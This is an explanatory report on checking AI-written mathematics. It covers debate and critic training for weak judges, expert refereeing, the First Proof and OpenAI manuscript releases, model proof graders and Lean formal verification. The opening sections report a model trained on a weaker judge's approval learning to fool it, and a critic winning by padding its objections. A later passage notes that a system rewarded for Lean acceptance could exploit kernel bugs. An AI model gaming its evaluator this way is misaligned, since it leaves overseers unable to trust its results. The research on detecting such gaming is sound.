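Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with *prover–verifier games*, repeatedly training models to write solutions that a small model could evaluate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this training aims for reasoning that is easy to follow, which doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

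A model rewarded only for a weak checker's approval can learn to fool the checker. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. They knew the right answers but did not use them in training. As training went on, the judge approved more of the model's answers, but fewer of the model's answers were right.

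In a second version, the trained model also played a critic that argued against each solution, and it was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. The gain at the peak is small, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

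The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long text. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it leaves less room to explain a subtle flaw.

### Debates with people and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, who chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. About half the participants in each experiment began with a false belief about the subject. In the main debate experiment, each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

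The debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single model argued for one assigned statement and the person could ask it questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not raise it further.

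Debate had mixed results with AI judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An evaluator who uses a cheap model as the judge could therefore do worse with a debate than without one.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. They used programming problems and logic puzzles with solutions they could check automatically. One model proposed a solution, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score for sorting right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points out of 100. The judge accepted wrong solutions less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and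 the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

Elasky and colleagues found that the judge gained as much from one critique as from a full debate with rebuttals, though they acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. An evaluator can try this with little effort by asking a second model for one objection that she can test, such as an input on which the program fails.

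*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative to debate in which two models work through their disagreement together before the judge decides. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges 3.7% and 2.8% worse. All these judges assessed a short statement or a single solution, so the results are weak evidence about disputes over a forty-page report.

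### The price of asking for a program

Asking for output that is easier to check can make the answers worse. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

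Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted the puzzles in two ways, either drawing the answer directly or writing a program that turned one grid into the other. Checking a drawn answer requires the key, but anyone can run a program on the examples to see whether it reproduces them. The model solved 93 puzzles by drawing answers directly and 68 with the best method that required a program.

The comparison gives the bare answers some advantage, because that method made 16.7 model calls per puzzle and the program methods made at most 16. Counting partial credit, one bare answer per grid scored 63.8, and the program methods needed roughly four to seven times as many calls to match that. In a repeat with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap widened to more than 30 puzzles. Either model may have seen these public puzzles during training.

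Most of the programs that gave wrong answers had passed the check. For 106 of the 120 puzzles, the model found a program that reproduced every example, but it solved at most 68 of those puzzles. Programs that passed were right at most 64% of the time, compared with 78% for the bare answers. Many rules can fit the same examples, and the programs often followed one that the puzzle's author didn't intend. Failing the check was much more informative, because programs that failed it almost never gave the right answer.

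The check did reduce the number of calls, because the model could stop once it had two programs that reproduced the examples but gave different answers for the new grid. With a limit of 16 attempts, this rule saved 38% of the calls without lowering the score. Stopping at the first program that reproduced the examples saved 73%, but the model solved about ten fewer puzzles.

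## Checking a long proof written in ordinary mathematical language

Most proofs, whether people or AI systems write them, are prose mixed with formulas and come without a certificate that a program could check, so an expert has to read them. Mathematicians call this refereeing, after the referees who review papers for journals before publication.

### What a referee does

A referee usually starts with the statement of the theorem. She checks that it is the one the author set out to prove, that every term is defined, and that the conditions aren't so strict that hardly anything meets them. These checks don't establish whether the argument works, but they can catch a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Most of the technically correct answers to the Erdős problems turned out to be proofs of this kind.

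She then looks at the structure. Taking the lemmas for granted, she asks whether the theorem follows from them and which lemma contains the main difficulty. If experts have failed to solve a problem for thirty years, a proof in which every step looks routine probably contains an error. This check can miss an error in a lemma she had no reason to suspect. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 papers whose authors had later announced a mistake, all from arXiv, a website where mathematicians post work before publication. A referee who checked only the structure could easily have accepted the following two. In one, a set had to satisfy two equations, but the proof of Lemma 5 considered only one of them, and the authors no longer know whether their main result is true. In the other, the calculation in Lemma 4.1 was wrong,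 but the main results still held after the correction.

A reader checking a proof line by line asks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Barkallah and colleagues give an example from an AI system's solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early result shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. A reader who remembers the early result only roughly will probably accept the later step, because both statements sound reasonable. When the proof cites a theorem, the reader also has to open the cited paper to check whether the theorem needs a condition that the proof never established.

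Finally, she tries the argument on cases where she knows the answer. Fermat's last theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 2 there are solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². A supposed proof that never uses n > 2 would also rule these out, so she can reject it without finding the faulty line. Passing such tests proves much less than failing one. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

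Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, and Wiles needed another year to repair it, according to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*. In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that terrible mathematicians also tend to write terribly and stress the wrong things, which used to warn readers early. AI systems write convincingly whether or not they are right, so a referee who skims their proofs will find fewer of these warning signs.

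### How First Proof graded AI proofs

First Proof, a project by 11 mathematicians, has tested AI systems on research problems twice in 2026. For the first batch, the team chose ten lemmas from its members' unreleased papers and gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The Sociable reported that the team found models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

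OpenAI attempted all ten First Proof problems with an internal model and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of six proofs under discussion, and a later Scientific American article describes five as apparently correct.

Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that the team set the problems on 5 February and released results early on 14 February. Solving took up a week of that time, which left about two days for the first verdicts. Formal peer review was still to come.

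The second batch, in June, had stricter rules and allowed only publicly available models. The entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic groups, according to Scientific American. Together, the systems answered six or seven of the ten problems essentially correctly. A problem counted as solved if any system solved it, so this figure overstates how often a single system's proof is sound. The systems also produced a lot of garbage, which someone had to separate from the good work.

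Two or three mathematicians refereed each of the 39 solutions, so the project needed between 78 and 117 referee reports. If each report takes a working day, that is about four to six months of one expert's time for ten problems.

The referees often didn't agree on a clear verdict. Barkallah and colleagues wanted to turn the reports into a test for automatic checkers, so they needed proofs with a settled grade. They first dropped every solution by one system whose proofs each contained many errors, which left 29 or 30. Of these, they kept only proofs that every referee had rated as needing major revisions or that every referee had rated essentially flawless. That left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The other 13 or 14, nearly half, include split verdicts and possibly some proofs that all referees gave a grade in between.

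Some of the errors explain why referees' judgments might differ. One proof gave an incorrect and imprecise definition of an object from a specialised theory. Another needed to show that a certain transformation reverses a relation between geometric objects, but asserted this without any calculation. A referee who knows how to fill such a gap may regard it as a missing detail, while one who doesn't may think the proof has skipped the main difficulty.

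### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

First Proof needed dozens of referee reports for ten problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

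OpenAI's 722 manuscripts form 372 result families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, and the rest have only a prose proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), drawing on Retraction Watch, describes a sign error that invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two derived manuscripts used. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating a citation. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts, the number Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026)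 gives. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals and a formalised share of about 42%.

Mathematicians struggled even to find what they should read. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called the list of abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages, overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts close to his field of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found the citations in the texts he read better than he was used to.

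Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the majority that have not been formalised. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally checked manuscripts first, which would have given readers fewer to start with.

### Why 3 in 722 is not an error rate

Three bad manuscripts out of 722 is 0.4%, but that figure depends on how many manuscripts people had read closely by 7 October. Three would be 6% of those read if they had read 50, and 0.4% if they had read 700.

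Reports disagree about who found the problems. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae's November article, citing Scientific American, credits experts. If an audit covered every manuscript, 0.4% is a rough estimate of the share with problems that the audit could catch. Outside experts would have read whatever interested them, and nobody recorded how much they read.

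The count of three also depends on the unit and on the definition of an error. One wrong sign caused all three withdrawals, so counting mistakes instead of manuscripts gives one. Adding the 14 revised manuscripts to the three withdrawn ones gives 17 of 722, or 2.4%. Some of those revisions may have been as trivial as the citation, but The Conversation, as relayed by Infobae, reported that some of the corrected manuscripts had faults that invalidated their conclusions.

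A mathematician who wants to use a published result needs to know what share of the release is wrong, while someone who plans to give the model her own problem needs to know how often it produces a wrong proof before anyone selects the good ones. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems posed, and the release contains little about the remaining attempts. The model may have given up on most of them or written confident but wrong proofs. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. In First Proof's early test, by contrast, everyone knew that the models had attempted ten lemmas and that two of their proofs had held up.

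### A random sample that would give an error rate

An evaluator could estimate the share of wrong results in the release with about as many referee reports as First Proof collected in June.

She starts from the version of 6 October. OpenAI promised to keep earlier versions public, so the withdrawn and revised manuscripts are still available. If she drew from the current version, she would measure the errors a reader faces today, after readers and OpenAI have removed the ones they found.

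She treats each family of papers as one unit and checks its main result, because companion papers often rest on the same argument. If the 42% holds across families, about 156 of the 372 families have a formal proof of the main result and 216 do not. For those 156, the main check is whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, so she puts them in a separate stratum. She can also set aside the few results that didn't follow OpenAI's standard procedure, such as the one on the Riemann zeta function, and have referees check all of them.

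She draws 50 of the 216 with a random number generator. She decides beforehand that a manuscript has a fatal error if the version published on 6 October doesn't prove its main statement, even if someone has since repaired the proof. She puts gaps that a specialist can fill in a few lines into a separate class. Two referees separately read each main result, and a third settles disagreements. That takes 100 reports plus the third readings.

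Some of the 50 manuscripts will be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The evaluator keeps unintelligible manuscripts in the sample, records them as unproved and reports the results with and without them.

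If the referees find no fatal errors in the 50, up to 11 of the 216 families, or 5.1%, could still have one. If they find five, the best estimate is 10%, or about 22 families, and the upper bound is about 20%, or 43 families. If the referees catch only 70% of fatal errors, up to about 16 families, instead of 11, could have one even after a clean sample. She can measure their detection rate by adding a few papers with known mistakes, such as early versions of the arXiv papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected, as long as the referees don't recognise them.

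### Model graders for proofs

Melissa Lee asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results. The reply called the result "a serious hallucination" and warned against citing it without a complete expert audit. Until an expert does that audit, nobody can tell whether the reply was right or a false alarm. Testing a model grader requires proofs whose errors experts have already found.

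The simplest grader is a model that is given the problem and the proof and asked which steps are wrong. Even models that are good at writing proofs can be poor at this. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

Their own method checks a proof in blocks. A model first rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then takes one module at a time, assumes the results that module relies on are right, and checks whether the argument establishes the conclusion. In the olympiad example, this puts the early result about a number and its negative next to the lemma that misuses it, so the mismatch is easy to see. Finally, a model collects the objections, discards trivial ones according to a chosen standard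 of strictness, and gives a verdict. Since a model's output varies from run to run, the whole procedure runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

The rewritten proof may not be faithful to the original. If the rewriting model fixed a gap without flagging it, the checker would approve a better proof than the one submitted. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the two versions and correct discrepancies. On competition proofs, rewriting helped even when a model graded the whole rewritten proof in a single call instead of block by block.

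They compared the block method with the simple prompt on three collections of proofs. The first, Hard2Verify, has 200 AI-written proofs of 80 competition problems, with every step marked right or wrong. The second is 100 arXiv papers containing 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. The third is 16 First Proof solutions, in which referees found 24 errors.

| Proofs | Errors missed by the simple prompt | Errors missed by the block method |
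|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, 8 runs | about 10% | about 10% |
| arXiv papers, 8 runs | roughly 40% | roughly 40%, somewhat fewer |
| First Proof, 1 run | 46% | 34% |
| First Proof, repeated runs | about 46% | 29% |

Graders missed far more errors in research mathematics than in competition proofs, even though the First Proof test used a stronger model (GPT-5.5) than the other two tests (GPT-5.4 mini). Repeating the simple prompt barely helped on First Proof, and the model tended to overlook the same errors again.

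An evaluator who accepts unflagged proofs needs to know how often a flawed one gets through. Suppose she gives a research proof a 50% chance of being sound and believes that a flawed proof would contain a single error. If one run of the block method misses such an error 34% of the time, then a run that flags nothing should raise her estimate to about 75%. That estimate helps her decide what to read first, but few mathematicians would build on a result with a one in four chance of being wrong.

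Few long papers will come back without flags. On the arXiv papers, both methods raised several objections per paper that matched no error the authors had disclosed. Some of these may be real errors that nobody had noticed. But if most papers draw objections, the rule of rejecting a paper for a single objection would reject good and bad papers alike, and a list of suspicious places would be more useful than the verdict.

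The 1,600 runs on Hard2Verify, eight for each proof, cost about $264 with the block method and $30 with the simple prompt, or $1.32 and 15 cents a proof. The block method found about the same share of errors and wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. At the 79 cents a minute implied by OpenAI's estimate for GDPval reviews, it recovers the extra $1.17 if it saves an expert a minute and a half of checking false flags on each proof. Running it on all 722 manuscripts at the same price would cost less than $1,000, though long research papers and a stronger model would cost more. The evaluator could then combine the flags with her referees' verdicts on the 50 random families to narrow the estimate, as in two-stage grading.

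### Certifying some answers and leaving the rest

A grader can also decline to judge. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built a system that certifies an answer only if every step passes a separate check. It rewrites the solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. A computation can turn 2x + 3 = 7 into x = 2, but it can't divide by a quantity that might be zero unless an earlier step has shown that it isn't. An assumption must appear in the list before a step can use it, so an unstated assumption shows up as an unjustified change.

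Theoria certified answers to 105 of 185 expert-level questions, and 96 of those answers were right. An evaluator who accepted all the certified answers unread would have accepted nine wrong ones (8.6%, 95% interval 4.6% to 15.5%) and would still have had to check the other 80 answers herself. The questions ask for an answer rather than a proof, so the test is quite different from refereeing a forty-page proof.

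Model judges that read the whole solution at once were about as precise when they accepted the same number of answers, but the two approaches often failed on different questions. Of the questions on which at least one failed, both failed on only 14% to 36%. If they make about equally many mistakes, accepting only answers that both accept would remove roughly half to three quarters of the wrong answers, along with some right ones.

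Saldivar and Slivinski also planted errors in 95 proofs. The step-by-step judges caught 94.7% of them and the whole-solution judges 83.2%. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the rates were 90.6% and 62.5%. The step-by-step judges also caught all the invented citations, while the whole-solution judges caught 90%. The two did equally well on arithmetic mistakes and misapplied theorems, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted, because a wrong number is as easy to see in prose as in a list of states.

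These detection rates are much higher than those on the First Proof solutions, where AI systems had made the errors on their own. The systems and tests differ, but planted errors are probably easier to find, so an evaluator checking a research proof should expect rates closer to those on First Proof.

Theoria can also certify a correct argument about the wrong problem. If the first state says "at least" where the problem says "at most", every later step may still have a valid justification. A separate judge compares the first state with the problem to catch such errors, but Saldivar and Slivinski concede that subtle misreadings can survive, so the evaluator still has to make the comparison herself.

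## Letting a machine check the proof: what people still have to check

The referee of a prose proof judges both the theorem and the steps that lead to it. With a formal proof, a program checks the steps, and it can check millions of them in minutes. A person still has to check whether the theorem stated at the top of the file is the one the author was supposed to prove.

### How Lean checks a proof

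Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for verifying software. Mathematicians adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Here is a small Lean theorem stating that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
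  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement that if a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n. The last three lines are the proof. They take k and m from the assumptions, use k + m as n, and prove the arithmetic with `omega`, a command that searches for proofs of simple equations.

Lean turns these commands into a *proof term*, which spells out every logical step, and passes the term to the kernel. The kernel accepts the term only if it proves the statement exactly as written. If a bug in `omega` produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it. *Lecture 14*, a set of MIT course notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The check is the same whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof.

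The kernel can accept a proof that still has gaps. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the usual ones. A file can declare a new axiom, which assumes something instead of proving it. `sorry` makes Lean accept a lemma without proof, along with everything that depends on it. The command `native_decide` hands part of the work to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Mathlib needs only three standard axioms, which nearly all mathematicians accept. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, so anyone can find these gaps in seconds.

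The kernel is itself a program, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Bugs matter more when an AI system writes the proofs. Developers train these systems by trial and error, rewarding them when Lean accepts a proof, so a system could learn to exploit a bug without anyone intending it.

Programmers have therefore written other kernels. Lean (2026) lists the official C++ kernel and alternatives such as nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug. The project's public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs anyone's kernel on a fixed set of proofs.

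Two kernels may share a bug if one is based on the other's design. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel that its author wrote from scratch instead of adapting nanoda's code. Kiota computes two properties that the proof file also supplies, which suggests that some other kernels take them from the file. It checks all of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes. On a proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, it stopped after about seven minutes without accepting or rejecting the proof.

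### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began the work that led to his proof on 6 October 2026, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made the decisive step on 15 November. On 20 November he released a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading the library at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 603 days.

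The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes their joint statement of "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and HeadTopics describe the checks he and others had finished by 22 November.

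| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files in Lean | No errors | A step that the official kernel rejects |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard axioms | An unproved gap, or an assumption such as the hypothesis itself |
| Rebuild the project on an isolated machine with no network | The same export, 61.5 billion bytes long | Interference with the first build, or hidden downloads |
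| Run nanoda on the whole export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s | A bug that only the official kernel has |
| Run con-leche, another independent checker, on the whole export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s | A bug that the official kernel and nanoda share |
| Run lean4lean on every file | All accepted, five after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps | A further kernel's disagreement |
| Compare the five theorems with the intended statements, using two tools | All match | A proof of something easier |

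The export is a file containing the finished proof terms as plain data. Lean source files can run programs during compilation, so a malicious file could try to tamper with the checking. A checker that reads only the export never runs those programs.

The official kernel had accepted every file separately by 22 November, but two longer runs of it were still going. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and found no errors. According to unwire.hk, dozens of people compiled the library successfully.

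Alpöge and Claude took 41 days to get from the start of the work to the decisive step and its extension, and nanoda took 28 minutes to check the proof, which gives a checking ratio of about 1 in 2,000. The 41 days are calendar time, used because nobody knows how long a skilled person would have taken alone. The ratio also leaves out the time spent writing the proof in Lean, which counts as production here. If the proof had been in prose, the referees would have had to do most of the work of filling in the steps.

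OpenAI also used Lean for its Navier–Stokes result in September, which solved one version of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that its system needed less than a week. On the same day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on related equations with Alpöge, announced three results with Lean-verified proofs. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that he held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it. A prose proof would have gone to colleagues at this stage, and they might have spent months looking for the kind of mistake that Buckmaster was using Lean to rule out.

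### Is it the right theorem?

The programs that checked Alpöge's proof would accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs, but that is true only of its steps.

If someone writes Fermat's last theorem in Lean and forgets to require that the numbers be positive, the theorem becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system could refute it in one line, and every kernel would accept the refutation. Too many conditions can cause the opposite problem. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring n to be both greater and less than 2, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

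Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis is a single line. It requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, with exceptions for the point 1 and for the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The usual zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The exception for 1 prevents that arbitrary value from affecting the statement.

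A specialist can read that line in a minute, but she also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and the definitions beneath it. There are good reasons to trust them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the definition and the formal hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have shaped them to fit it. They also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, an established result about prime numbers, which would have been difficult if the definition were badly wrong. Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

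Readers can also expect too much from a correct statement. The five theorems include a generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Alpöge's library doesn't prove similar conjectures about wider families. Someone who cites the "generalised" hypothesis has to check which version her argument needs.

Few problems have a formal statement that experts agreed on before the proof arrived. In 2025 someone announced a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that turned out not to be one. On Lean Zulip, a forum for Lean users, the author conceded that the first version was more like a sketch. He had misunderstood how Lean treats functions outside their usual domain, and he promised that his new version proved the hypothesis instead of only defining it. A Lean definition can name any statement, true or false, and the file will still compile.

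Left to Solve is a website that lists open problems and invites people to try solving them with AI agents. According to Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, the site listed 45,232 problems, and media reports on 1 December credited it with 2,616 solutions. DeMillo writes that thousands of submissions that passed the mechanical check need further judgment, and that many have already turned out to answer the wrong question. He is a long-standing critic of formal verification and does not say how many submissions answered the wrong question.

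An evaluator could estimate how many of the 2,616 solutions answer the wrong question by drawing 59 at random and having a specialist compare each formal statement with the problem as its author posed it. If all 59 match, she can be 95% confident that the number is below about 130. The specialist wouldn't need to read any proofs, but he would often have to find the original paper and work out what the problem's author meant.

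A project can also have one party write the formal statement and another prove it. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) took its theorem from lean-eval, a benchmark that supplies the exact formal statement. The prover then cannot make the theorem easier, though the benchmark's statement may still be wrong.

### The work of getting definitions right

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended problem can take much longer than the statement's length suggests. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Lean users formalised a theorem by Peter Scholze about Ext groups. As Kevin Buzzard recalled on Lean Zulip (2025), fewer than ten lines of the paper reduced the theorem to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects. They formalised the eight-page proof of that concrete statement in six months. Formalising those few lines took more than a year, because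 Mathlib did not yet contain the objects they mentioned.

Buzzard has always opposed trusting AI systems to formalise definitions. A wrong lemma usually makes a proof fail, so the AI system gets an error message and can try again. A wrong definition produces no error message and may make the proof easier. An evaluator with little time should therefore first read the definitions that are new to the project, especially those the main theorem mentions directly. Older definitions in Mathlib have had many more users who would have noticed strange consequences.

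An expert can miss small differences between a Lean statement and the intended theorem. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5 instead of 3. A number theorist reading a formula in Lean will naturally give the minus sign its usual meaning. She can guard against this by asking Lean to evaluate the formula on a few small cases where she knows the answer.

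Formalising can also expose faults in the original proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* describes FormalFlow, a system in which AI agents translate a long prose proof into Lean. The project made several corrections to the published proof. When a published proof is wrong, the formaliser has to decide what the theorem should have been, so people checking the formal version can no longer use the original as an exact standard.

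After the kernel accepts a change, FormalFlow has AI reviewers compare it with the paper. Those reviewers are model graders, so an evaluator should test them with planted wrong statements. The kernel's near-perfect record on proof steps doesn't show how often the reviewers miss a mistranslation. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, a tool meant to make it easier to audit whether Lean statements match a paper.

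### A proof that nobody understands yet

The mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called Alpöge's proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Alpöge largely agrees. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and credits Claude with the crucial steps. He warned in a footnote that his account of those steps came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

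Whether this matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. A programmer who uses the test only needs the hypothesis to be true, and the Lean check settles that about as well as anyone could ask. A mathematician who hopes to solve another problem with the same ideas needs to know why the proof works, which could take months to understand.

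Mathematicians have started on that work. Rubinstein has published a draft that explains the methods, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a lot. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI assistance, and mathematicians are still working through it. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo considers the draft far from ready.

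The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The wait gives people time to object to the statement, and a referee who tries to explain the argument may notice if it proves less than readers assumed.

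### Proving that a program is correct

Programmers can use the same method to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, and the kernel then checks the proof.

Writing machine-checked proofs of software used to take so much expert time that few projects attempted it. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives twenty years for seL4, the small core of an operating system, and six for CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. The seL4 figure must mean years of one person's work, because a team completed the original proof in 2009 after only a few years.

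AI systems have greatly reduced the work people have to do. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a translation of 1,276 statements from a logic textbook into Lean, with a proof that each translation matches its original. AI models completed 97% of them without help. The company's staff did six of the hardest by hand in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people alone would have needed 2.5 person-years for the verification and another three months for the translation.

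That is a company's estimate for its own product, and textbook statements are much easier to work with than an operating system. The task also avoided the hardest part of verifying software, which is writing the specification. A correct translation has to match its original, so a program could write the specification for every statement automatically. Most software has no original to match, and Metz points out that someone must first write down how the application should behave.

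Google DeepMind's project on Signal, a private messaging app, deals with something closer to ordinary software. AI agents working with its AlphaProof Code system wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics of Signal's encryption. They wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled library, the machine instructions that run on a phone, meets the specification. Because the proof covers these instructions, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

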